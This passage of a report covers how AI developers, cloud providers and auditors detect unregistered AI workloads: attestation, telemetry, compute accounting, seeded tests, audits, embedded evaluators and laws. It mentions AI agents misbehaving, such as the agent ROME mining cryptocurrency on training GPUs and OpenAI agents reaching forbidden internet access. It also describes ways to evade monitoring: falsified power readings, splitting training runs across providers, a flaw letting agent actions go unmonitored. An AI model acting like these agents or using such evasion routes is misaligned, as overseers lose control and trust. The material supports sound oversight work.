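The table shows how long it took to notice each problem separately from how long it took to identify its cause, stop it or tell those affected. The Hugging Face breach has two rows because each company saw different evidence.

| Case | First signal | Who saw it | Delay before they noticed | What took longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alerts, including mining-like traffic | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the training team | Unknown | Finding the cause, also an unknown time |
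| Hugging Face breach, seen from OpenAI | Agents' messages and forbidden internet access | A team at OpenAI | About two weeks after the first known message on 12 May | Shutting down the tests, which began 54 days later |
| Hugging Face breach, seen from Hugging Face | Several related security alerts | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | Two to five days after the first access | Identifying OpenAI's agents, about nine days after the first access |
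| Medicare portal | Records of old agent runs | OpenAI's reviewers | About 54 days | Telling the government, 83 days after the access |

The delay in the Medicare case is usually given as 84 days, which counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. With both dates in Australian time, it is 83 days. The one-day error is minor here, but mixing time zones in an investigation could make an alert appear ten hours or more away from the command that caused it.

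The Medicare case is also a reason to keep agents' records longer. OpenAI could find the access after 54 days because it still had records of the run. If it had deleted them after 30 days, its August review would have found nothing. With a 60-day limit, it would have had less than a week to spare.

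## What a cloud provider cannot see inside a customer's machines

OpenAI, Hugging Face and Services Australia could all investigate by reading their own logs. A cloud provider in Modal's position usually has to judge a workload from outside, because the most useful logs are inside the customer's machines and belong to the customer.

Suppose a provider rents eight machines, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, to a tenant from 6 p.m. on Friday until 8 a.m. on Monday. The tenant has said it will use them for inference. The provider's records might look like this:

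| Record | What the provider knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company name, billing address, bank card, network addresses of logins | Whether the person logging in works there |
| Machines | 64 GPUs for 62 hours, or 3,968 GPU-hours | Which jobs ran on them |
| Power | About 60 kilowatts for most of the weekend | Whether anyone approved the work |
| Network | Heavy traffic between the machines, 40 GB sent outside | What the traffic contained |
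| Storage | 900 GB of encrypted files | Whether any of them are weights |

The provider can at least estimate how much computing the tenant could have done. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and his co-authors call this compute accounting, and the simplest version needs only billing records:

operations = GPUs × peak operations per second × seconds × average utilisation

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the GPUs averaged 34% of that, which is the rate Heim and his co-authors assume for a large training run, the weekend comes to:

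64 × 10^15 × 223,200 × 0.34 ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 operations

At 180 billion operations per token, the tenant could have trained a model of Heron's size on about 27 billion tokens. That is far too few to build a leading model from scratch, but plenty for fine-tuning. The provider can't tell from this estimate whether the tenant trained anything.

A provider could technically read an ordinary virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor, and contracts are the main reason it doesn't. Providers generally promise not to look at customer data unless the customer agrees, the cluster needs repair or the law compels them. Privacy law also limits what providers can do with data about individuals, though the EU's data protection law restricts data about companies much less. A provider could therefore more easily share a company's GPU-hours with a regulator than the prompts that the company's users typed.

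Tenants can also encrypt stored files and network traffic with keys that the provider doesn't have. Confidential computing extends this protection to data in memory.

### Asking providers to check large workloads

Heim and his co-authors propose that governments use cloud providers to help oversee AI companies, much as they use banks to help detect money laundering. The checks would work roughly as follows:

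1. The provider lists the machine configurations that are large enough to train a leading model efficiently.
2. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants one of them, including who ultimately owns the company.
3. It asks the customer to declare what it will run.
4. It compares the declaration with the customer's GPU-hours, power use and network traffic.
5. It investigates mismatches and, where the law allows, reports the customer or cuts off its access.

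Providers already collect most of the records the proposal requires, so the main additions are the declaration and the comparison. The comparison would have the same false-alarm problem as the training classifiers. It also couldn't show which model or data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a required safety test. According to the proposal, providers currently can't verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data.

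One objection to the proposal is privacy, because a government could demand the records for purposes unrelated to AI. In an example cited in the proposal, the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. To limit this risk, providers would keep only high-level usage records, cover only the few companies working at the largest scale, and report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. These limits seem a good answer for training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, but they would be a poor one if providers had to look for unregistered eight-GPU jobs, because they would then have to monitor many small businesses too.

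Another objection is that compliance could be too expensive for smaller providers and developers, which would leave the largest cloud companies with even more of the market. The proposed solution is to set a high threshold and share standards and open-source tools. The proposal uses the US reporting threshold of the time, 10^26 operations, and estimates that reaching it would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. By the formula above, about 38,000 would be enough, but very few customers could rent even that many.

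Customers could also move their work to countries without these checks, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to do so. The proposed remedy is an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, possibly combined with limiting advanced chips to countries that take part. The paper acknowledges that this restriction could hurt US chipmakers and would work only while the US and its allies lead in making chips. Relocation seems the hardest of the three objections to answer, because customers can rent machines abroad much faster than governments can negotiate an agreement.

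### How confidential computing and attestation work

Confidential computing hides a workload from the machine's owner and prevents the owner from altering it, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). It runs the workload in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. This protection began with CPUs, and NVIDIA extended it to GPUs in 2023, starting with the generation that includes the H100. The GPU still needs a CPU with similar protection, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and a hypervisor that supports it, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025).

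A tenant shouldn't have to take the provider's word that the protection is on. Attestation lets the tenant, or anyone else acting as the verifier, check this remotely. On a machine with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, it works roughly like this:

1. Each manufacturer gives its chips secret keys and issues certificates for them.
2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that has a valid signature.
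3. When the virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes the software that it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
4. The verifier sends a new random number.
5. The CPU signs a statement, called a quote, that contains the measurements and the random number. The GPU signs a separate report on its own identity and firmware.
6. The verifier traces the signatures back to Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old quote.
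7. If everything matches, the verifier can release a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

The verifier learns that genuine chips loaded a particular set of software with the protection on. It doesn't see any prompts, replies or weights. It has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, but no longer the provider.

The company that runs Heron could use attestation to protect its weights on rented machines. It would build a model server that loads only the Heron 2.3 weights, and release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation quote matches that server. The server has to check the weights itself because the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware, not the model. An intruder who copied the encrypted weights to another machine couldn't run them without the key.

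The same protection prevents the provider from listing the processes in a confidential virtual machine or copying its memory in readable form. If an intruder rents such a machine with a stolen account, only someone with access from inside it could preserve that evidence. The provider can still see the machine's running time, power use and traffic volume, and can turn it off.

In return, the provider could ask the tenant for a quote. Suppose the tenant from the weekend example declared that it was running inference, and the quote matches a well-known model server that contains no training code. The match is probably better evidence than a power classifier could give, and the provider gets it without reading any prompts.

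However, somebody must first have examined that server and published its measurements. If the provider doesn't recognise the measurements, it learns only that the tenant loaded an unknown program on a genuine chip. Many tenants build their own software and change it every week, so somebody would have to review each new version. Heim and his co-authors suggest that tenants could eventually prove more specific facts this way, such as which data they trained on, but note that nobody has fully tested these methods in production.

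The protection also depends on the GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that H100s don't encrypt their own memory or the direct links between GPUs, so H100s working together have to send their data through the host computer to keep it secret. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, fixes both problems. In September 2025, only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in confidential mode for production use, and no provider offered Blackwell's B100 that way. By August 2026, researchers were measuring the speed of Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

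Security research on NVIDIA's system also seems to be at an early stage. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how the system works internally, to give other researchers a basis for studying its security.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation can prove that a tenant loaded approved software, but not that the tenant is using it for an approved purpose. A server running a staff assistant would produce the same attestation quote whether it was answering employees or an intruder. An agent's software is even harder to judge from a quote because it may include an approved Python interpreter that runs whatever code the agent writes later. When the AI agent ROME used its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, the approved training software was still running, so attestation would probably have succeeded.

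Launch measurements describe only what the machine loaded at startup. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the model server an hour later, the CPU can still sign a new attestation quote with the same measurements. Regular restarts would remove some intruders, but those intruders could return through the same flaw.

Finally, attestation covers only the machines that take part in it. If a tenant provides valid quotes for seven of its eight machines, the verifier has no information about the eighth. The provider can identify the missing machine by comparing the quotes with its billing records, but it can't do this for machines the tenant rents from someone else.

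### Readings that a tenant could falsify

A provider that can't look inside a machine has to rely more on telemetry, some of which comes from software that the tenant controls. A power reading starts at a sensor on the GPU and passes through the GPU's firmware, a driver and a monitoring program before it reaches the provider. On a bare-metal machine, the tenant manages the driver and the monitoring program and could change either one to send false readings. Making the monitoring program sign its readings wouldn't help if the key were on the same machine, because the tenant could use it to sign false ones.

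The provider can compare the readings with a power meter that the tenant can't reach. Suppose the software reports 200 watts for each of a server's eight GPUs, and the rest of the server normally draws about 2 kilowatts:

expected power = 8 × 0.2 + 2 = 3.6 kilowatts

If the meter shows 7.8 kilowatts but the software's figures add up to only 3.6, the other 4.2 are unexplained. The provider would have good reason to ask questions, although a faulty sensor could cause the same difference.

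Four main methods produce readings that the tenant's software can't change. Each exists in products to some extent, but the versions that could verify what an AI job is doing are still proposals or research.

| Method | Available in products | Still a proposal or in research |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU signs its own readings | Signed reports on the GPU's identity and firmware | Signed records of how the GPU was used |
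| A separate management processor reports on the server | Power and temperature readings, remote restart | Checking which kind of AI job is running |
| A probe outside the machine measures its power | Ordinary power meters | Classifying jobs by their power draw |
| The provider measures traffic on its own network | Traffic volumes and addresses | Checking all the traffic against the declared job |

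Readings signed by the GPU could reveal the most, because the GPU has direct access to the weights and calculations, but current GPUs don't keep tamper-evident records of their use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed firmware that would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in a chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about its training run to prove to an inspector how it had produced those weights.

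A simpler version would only check whether the weights in memory keep changing, as they do in training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as moderately feasible and estimates it could be ready in less than three years.

Management processors are more practical for now. Most datacenter servers have a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own network connection that the provider can use even when the main operating system is off. The controller can often get power and temperature readings without the tenant's driver, but these are usually too coarse to identify a job. The provider also has to keep the controller's firmware up to date, because a tenant who found a flaw in it might be able to take over the controller.

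External probes, such as the one that Gargiulo and Kulp put on a GPU's power cable, have classified jobs only in research so far. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining power sensors with a way of checking the tenant's declarations:

1. The tenant declares all of its work and keeps records of it.
2. A separate, trusted cluster repeats a sample of that work to see whether it gets the same results.
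3. The verifier estimates how much power the declared work should have used and compares this with the sensors' readings.

If the declared work accounts for only 70% of the power used, the other 30% may have gone to something the tenant didn't declare. But checking this requires a good estimate of how efficiently the declared job could run, and Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the unsolved problems. They also want tests for code and data that a tenant has designed to fool the repeated runs.

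A provider can measure traffic on its own network even if the tenant controls everything on the servers. A sudden rise in traffic between machines might suggest training, but encryption would hide the contents. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that would capture the data passing between chips so that someone could check it against the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, without requiring a processor that both sides trust.

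Baker and colleagues consider governments checking one another's use of thousands of chips, so some of their requirements are stricter than an ordinary provider's. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until much more research is done, and that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would be ready sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also criticises current policies for relying on hardware controls without demonstrating that they are feasible. A provider that combines readings from today's power meters, management processors and network counters could probably catch a tenant who lied carelessly about how busy the GPUs were, but one who kept all the readings consistent would be much harder to catch.

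### Work split between several providers

A tenant can also avoid attention by giving each provider only part of a large training run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule. The parts can run one after another, each starting from the previous part's weights, or at the same time, regularly exchanging updates.

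Seferis and Fist propose a two-stage check. In the first stage, each provider compares every workload with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above only some of them counts as potential training. Because small jobs can add up, they suggest setting the threshold for total operations far below the legal limit, such as 10^24 if the limit is 10^26.

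In the second stage, the providers or a regulator pool the reports and add up each customer's flagged workloads that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a customer split a run of 10^26 operations into 100 equal parts, each part would just reach the lower threshold, and the total would reach the legal one.

A customer could use even smaller parts, so the method also limits the combined speed. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and would fall too far behind its competitors if training took three years or more. A run of 10^26 operations that lasted exactly three years would need:

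10^26 / 95 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second

At 34% utilisation, that is about 3,100 H100s. A run using more GPUs than this would exceed the speed limit even if it were split across providers, as long as the providers recognised that the parts belonged together.

The method is based on reasoning about possible scenarios, not a trial with real providers' data. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can support leading training runs and that they will share reports, which Seferis and Fist say is only partly in place. The first stage would also raise many false alarms, because any workload with fast links counts as potential training and many ordinary AI clusters have them. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect to inspect only a few large companies.

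Regulators would also have to keep lowering the thresholds as training becomes more efficient. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations might need only about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail in one case, when the parts of a training run can train almost independently and exchange very little data. They cite experiments in which researchers trained small models of up to a billion weights on four separate servers and cut communication about 500-fold. They argue that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave detectable traffic in a leading training run, and that it was unclear whether these ways of reducing communication would work at that scale.

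*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that recent advances could allow training on the scale of leading models without a large datacenter. It suggests tracking chips, registering clusters based on their memory capacity and auditing suspicious purchases. No single measure would stop a determined government, but the paper argues that together they could expose a hidden training run.

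Pooling reports also works only if providers can tell when they are serving the same customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that apparently unrelated customers may be working for one actor. A developer with five shell companies could look like five smaller customers, so providers would need to know who owns each company. Even perfect pooling wouldn't help find an unregistered copy of Heron, because it needs only one GPU.

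### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that, like existing rules for banks, would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), they would also have to report when customers used their services for large AI training runs.

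The reporting duty would have required providers to know something about models they couldn't see. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the industry group i2Coalition, argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their models. That would be much easier for providers, but a customer who wanted to hide a training run could lie. Other critics said checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and US competitiveness.

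The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal doesn't appear to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws run by Georgetown University researchers, still listed it as "not yet enacted" in May 2026, but the entry's summary relied on a copy of the rule from March 2025. The AI reporting part of the proposal came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

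A different US rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires some checks on cloud customers. It concerns companies from China and certain other countries that rent advanced chips in datacenters elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that controls exports, had previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

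Under the new rule, a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a datacenter will give such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at about 750 H100s, including chips in linked datacenters. At 34% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 12 years to do 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much smaller customers than the reporting threshold Heim and his co-authors discussed. Datacenters that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

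Suppliers have to ask who a datacenter's customers are. If the datacenter refuses to say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train or supply models for the restricted companies, even if those customers aren't restricted themselves. GPU-hours and power readings can't show who a model is for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

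Even a thorough identity check would miss an intruder with a stolen password or an employee who starts an undeclared model, because both use the account of a company that has already passed the check. A verified contact still helps in both cases, because the provider can phone the company and ask whether it approved, for example, a job that ran on 64 GPUs all weekend.

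## Testing and auditing the monitoring

If the company that runs Heron gets no alerts for a month, it can't tell whether nobody ran an unregistered workload or the monitoring missed one. To find out, it can measure how much the monitoring covers, plant harmless workloads, and ask someone outside the security team to check the records.

### Five measures

Suppose the company has 128 machines in its cluster and rents another 12. Its figures might look like this:

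| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Machines that send usable readings / all machines owned or rented | 126 of 140, or 90% |
| GPU-hours attributed | Busy GPU-hours that match a valid register entry / all busy GPU-hours | 17,072 of 17,600 in a day, or 97% |
| Time to detection | Time from a workload's start until a person recognises it as unregistered | Median of 5 hours |
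| False alerts per analyst per day | False alerts / (analysts on duty × days) | 840 / (4 × 7) = 30 |
| Seeded tests found | Planted workloads found before a deadline / all planted workloads | 27 of 30, or 90% |

Operators should calculate sensor coverage using the total number of machines in bills and purchase records. If the security team counts only the machines that have its sensor, measured coverage will be close to 100% no matter how many machines it has missed.

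Even with 97% of GPU-hours attributed, the other 528 GPU-hours are equivalent to 22 GPUs running all day, which is enough for a model with a trillion weights. If a machine was on but sent no readings, the company should count its hours as unattributed, and it should report hours under exemptions separately.

Real incidents are a poor guide to detection time because they include only the intrusions that someone found. Planting test workloads avoids this problem if the operator also counts the ones its analysts miss. If analysts find four of ten planted workloads within an hour and never find the other six, the median detection time for those four is under an hour, even though most of the workloads went undetected.

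If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, 30 false alerts would take an analyst 15 hours, and she could get through at most 16 in an eight-hour shift. An alert shouldn't count as a detection if no reviewer opens it. AI developers face a similar limit on review time when they monitor their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a common arrangement in which AI monitors flag suspicious activity and human reviewers judge it.

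The company should look at all five measures together, because a team can easily improve one, such as false alerts, by making another worse.

### Planting harmless workloads

In a seeded test, the operator runs a harmless unregistered workload to see whether the monitoring detects it. For example, a tester could start an open-weight model on a rented machine and send it made-up prompts. The workload should have a GPU-hour limit, an automatic end time, and no access to real data or restricted weights.

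Two people outside the security team should keep a list of the tests, with each one's machine, account and start time. An analyst who finds a suspicious workload investigates it as usual, and checks with the list's keepers only before doing something disruptive, such as shutting down a cluster. Without this rule, analysts may start to dismiss real intruders as probable tests.

The tests should vary in at least four ways:

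| What varies | Examples | Weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Part of a GPU, one GPU, eight GPUs | Alarms that only notice large jobs |
| Location | The main cluster, a rented virtual machine, a recently bought firm's account | Missing accounts or sensors |
| Account type | An employee, a shared service account, an agent | Checks that assume a person is logged in |
| Kind of work | A model server, fine-tuning, an agent that calls an outside model | Classifiers that only recognise training |

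These examples alone give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, so the company would start with the ones that seem most likely or most harmful. It should also run tests at different times of day and on weekends, since the Hugging Face break-in began on a Saturday.

Some tests should pair the unregistered job with an otherwise identical job that has a valid register entry. If the monitoring flags both, it is probably reacting to an unfamiliar job and not to the missing entry. If it flags only the unregistered one, the register check is working.

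A repurposed agent is harder to imitate, because its job is already approved and only its actions are wrong. The company could instead add harmless but unapproved actions to records of an agent's work and see whether reviewers notice. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar method for testing AI monitors. Apollo, which studies AI models that deceive their developers, inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into coding sessions. It then asked 16 language models to rate the severity of what they saw on a scale from 1 to 10. This method tests how well a monitor judges a transcript, but not whether the transcript would have reached the monitor.

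### How much 30 successful tests prove

Suppose the company plants 30 workloads of one kind and finds them all. Its true miss rate for that kind could still be almost 10%. If the monitoring misses a share *m* of these workloads, and the tests are independent, the chance of finding all *n* of them is:

chance of finding all = (1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 10%, the chance of finding all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. That is unlikely but not absurd. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

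upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

For more than about 20 tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. A single miss raises the limit considerably:

| Tests | Upper limit if all are found | Upper limit if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Getting the limit down to 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a miss. If each test used one GPU for 24 hours at $3 an hour, the GPU time would cost $21,600. Analysts would spend 150 hours on the tests, at half an hour each. The schedule is a bigger obstacle, because at ten tests a month the programme would take two and a half years, and by then the company would probably have replaced some of the monitoring it was testing.

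The limit applies to a particular kind of workload only if all 30 tests used that kind. If the company plants five workloads of each of six kinds and finds them all, it can conclude that the average miss rate across the six is below 9.5%. For any one kind it has only five tests, so the limit is 45%.

The tests also need to be independent of each other. If a tester starts 30 copies of the same server on one machine on the same afternoon, one working sensor will find all of them. That result is closer to one test than to 30, because it provides almost no evidence about the other machines.

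### Workloads that nobody planted

The calculation covers only workloads like the planted ones. If every test used a model server under an employee's account, the results can't show whether the company would notice an agent using its approved GPUs for unapproved work.

Security teams that adjust their alerts after each failed test get better at detecting those tests, but may not get better at detecting anything else. Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier had a similar problem and did much worse on some disguises it had no examples of. Some new tests should therefore always be of a kind the team hasn't seen.

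An adversary who adapts is worse still, because they don't choose a method at random. Suppose the monitoring detects 98% of workloads of five kinds and 20% of a sixth, an average of 85% across the six. An intruder who learns which kind is hard to detect will use it, and the monitoring will miss them 80% of the time. For deliberate misuse, the lowest detection rate is therefore more informative than the average.

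An operator can also hire a red team to study the monitoring and look for ways around it. Red teams usually produce a list of weaknesses instead of a detection rate. METR and Redwood Research did something like this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept many of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. An operator should repeat the tests after such fixes, preferably with the same testers.

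### An audit in six steps

Seeded tests show whether the monitoring can find a workload. An audit checks whether the register and logs match what actually ran over a longer period. An auditor at the Heron company could do it as follows:

1. Fix the scope. The auditor lists the accounts, sites and subsidiaries to cover and chooses a period, such as July to September. She also records what she is leaving out and why.
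2. Get the raw records independently. She takes bills from the finance team or the cloud provider, and logs from the separate logging account, using her own read-only login. A spreadsheet prepared by the security team could omit the very machines that the team doesn't monitor.
3. Sample machines. She picks machines and dates at random from the bills and purchase records, then adds any machines that can read restricted weights.
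4. Trace each machine to a register entry. She finds out what ran there on that date and checks the owner, account, model and limits.
5. Trace register entries back to machines. She picks entries at random, looks for the workloads they describe and asks the owners about any she can't find.
6. Review exemptions. She checks who approved each one, when it expires and how many GPU-hours it covered.

The fourth step finds unregistered workloads, and the fifth finds stale entries that somebody could reuse. The source of the sample matters a great deal. Ines Varga's server, demo-3, was on the bill but never in the cluster's scheduler, so an auditor who sampled from the scheduler's records could not have picked it.

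Even a good sample can easily miss one server. Over 92 days, 140 machines add up to 12,880 machine-days. If the auditor samples 60 and every one matches an entry, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of machine-days have a mismatch. But a single hidden server that ran all quarter would account for only 92 of them, or 0.7%. The chance that her sample includes it is:

1 − (1 − 92/12,880)^60 ≈ 35%

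It would be better to automatically compare the bill with the register for all 12,880 machine-days, then use the sample to check the comparison by hand.

The auditor should also reopen some alerts that the security team has closed. OpenAI's on-call staff had a correct explanation for the 27 June alert, so an auditor who only checked whether each alert had an explanation would have found nothing wrong.

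### Internal, outside and embedded auditors

An internal audit team is the cheapest option and can start immediately. It knows the systems and can read almost everything, including trade secrets. But its members work for the company they are auditing, so they should at least report to somebody other than the head of security.

Outside auditors have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, although the company usually pays them and agrees the scope with them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that an auditor can give a favourable report on a narrow scope, and customers may read it as approval of the whole system. An auditor who helped design the controls also has a reason to approve them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter requirements for auditors, but both points apply to compute monitoring. For example, an audit of the main cluster would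 not cover rented machines.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model come too late, because a model could start a rogue deployment inside the company long before release. Such tests also can't show whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments.

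Anthropic and OpenAI have both started using embedded evaluators, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people and that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

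In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI gives each group the access its evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

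None of the announced projects is mainly about finding unregistered workloads. The closest is METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's examples of what evaluators may see, which include source code, model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, but not bills or scheduler records.

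Evaluators would need such records to test some claims about monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that an embedded evaluator could check, including that the developer has monitors in all its internal deployments and that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment. To check the first, an evaluator needs a list of deployments that doesn't come from the monitoring team, and comparing GPU-hours with bills is one of the few ways to get it. Seeded tests would be a good way to check the second.

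Compute records are also among the hardest to publish. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it considers commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. This is broader than the limited redactions CNA described, so the assessment may have had different terms. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In the earlier OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose redactions.

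A public report that omits the underlying evidence can still be useful if readers trust the evaluator and know what it was allowed to see. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. For compute monitoring, an evaluator could probably publish the share of GPU-hours it traced to registered jobs without revealing the total number of GPU-hours.

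In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people who concentrated on the comparison of bills, schedulers and register entries could still run it, because most of it is automatic.

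Evaluators' independence is a separate concern. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, although the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

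### Which audits the law requires

Few existing rules require an outside audit of an AI developer, and none of the three below clearly requires anyone to check compute records for unregistered workloads.

| Rule | Status | Internal deployments | Compute records | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes | Not named | Every year |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Partly | Total computing used for training | Not required |
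| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Unclear | Not named | Yes, with no set method |

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as otherwise very similar.

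The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before the governor signed it, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and covers internal use separately. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of these risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

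The bill doesn't mention GPU-hours, job records or a register of running models. An auditor could still ask for some of these records, because she is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. Logs of who read the weights would be an obvious place to start. How far auditors go will probably depend on what each developer has promised in its published safety framework.

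The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The wording doesn't make clear whether a joint business group like Accenture and Anthropic's counts as a financial interest. The developer can also redact trade secrets from the audit report before sending a copy to the state, so officials may not see the compute figures even if the auditor did.

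The bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but its definition of these incidents would exclude most unregistered workloads. Theft of weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

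Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how much computing they used to train each model and to give regulators this figure on request. Because the figure covers only training, it wouldn't reveal an extra copy of the model answering requests. The Act's introductory text also exempts models that a company uses purely internally, if this use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer's research agents might or might not qualify. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the US and EU and found that most could be read as covering internal deployment. A company could still argue that they don't.

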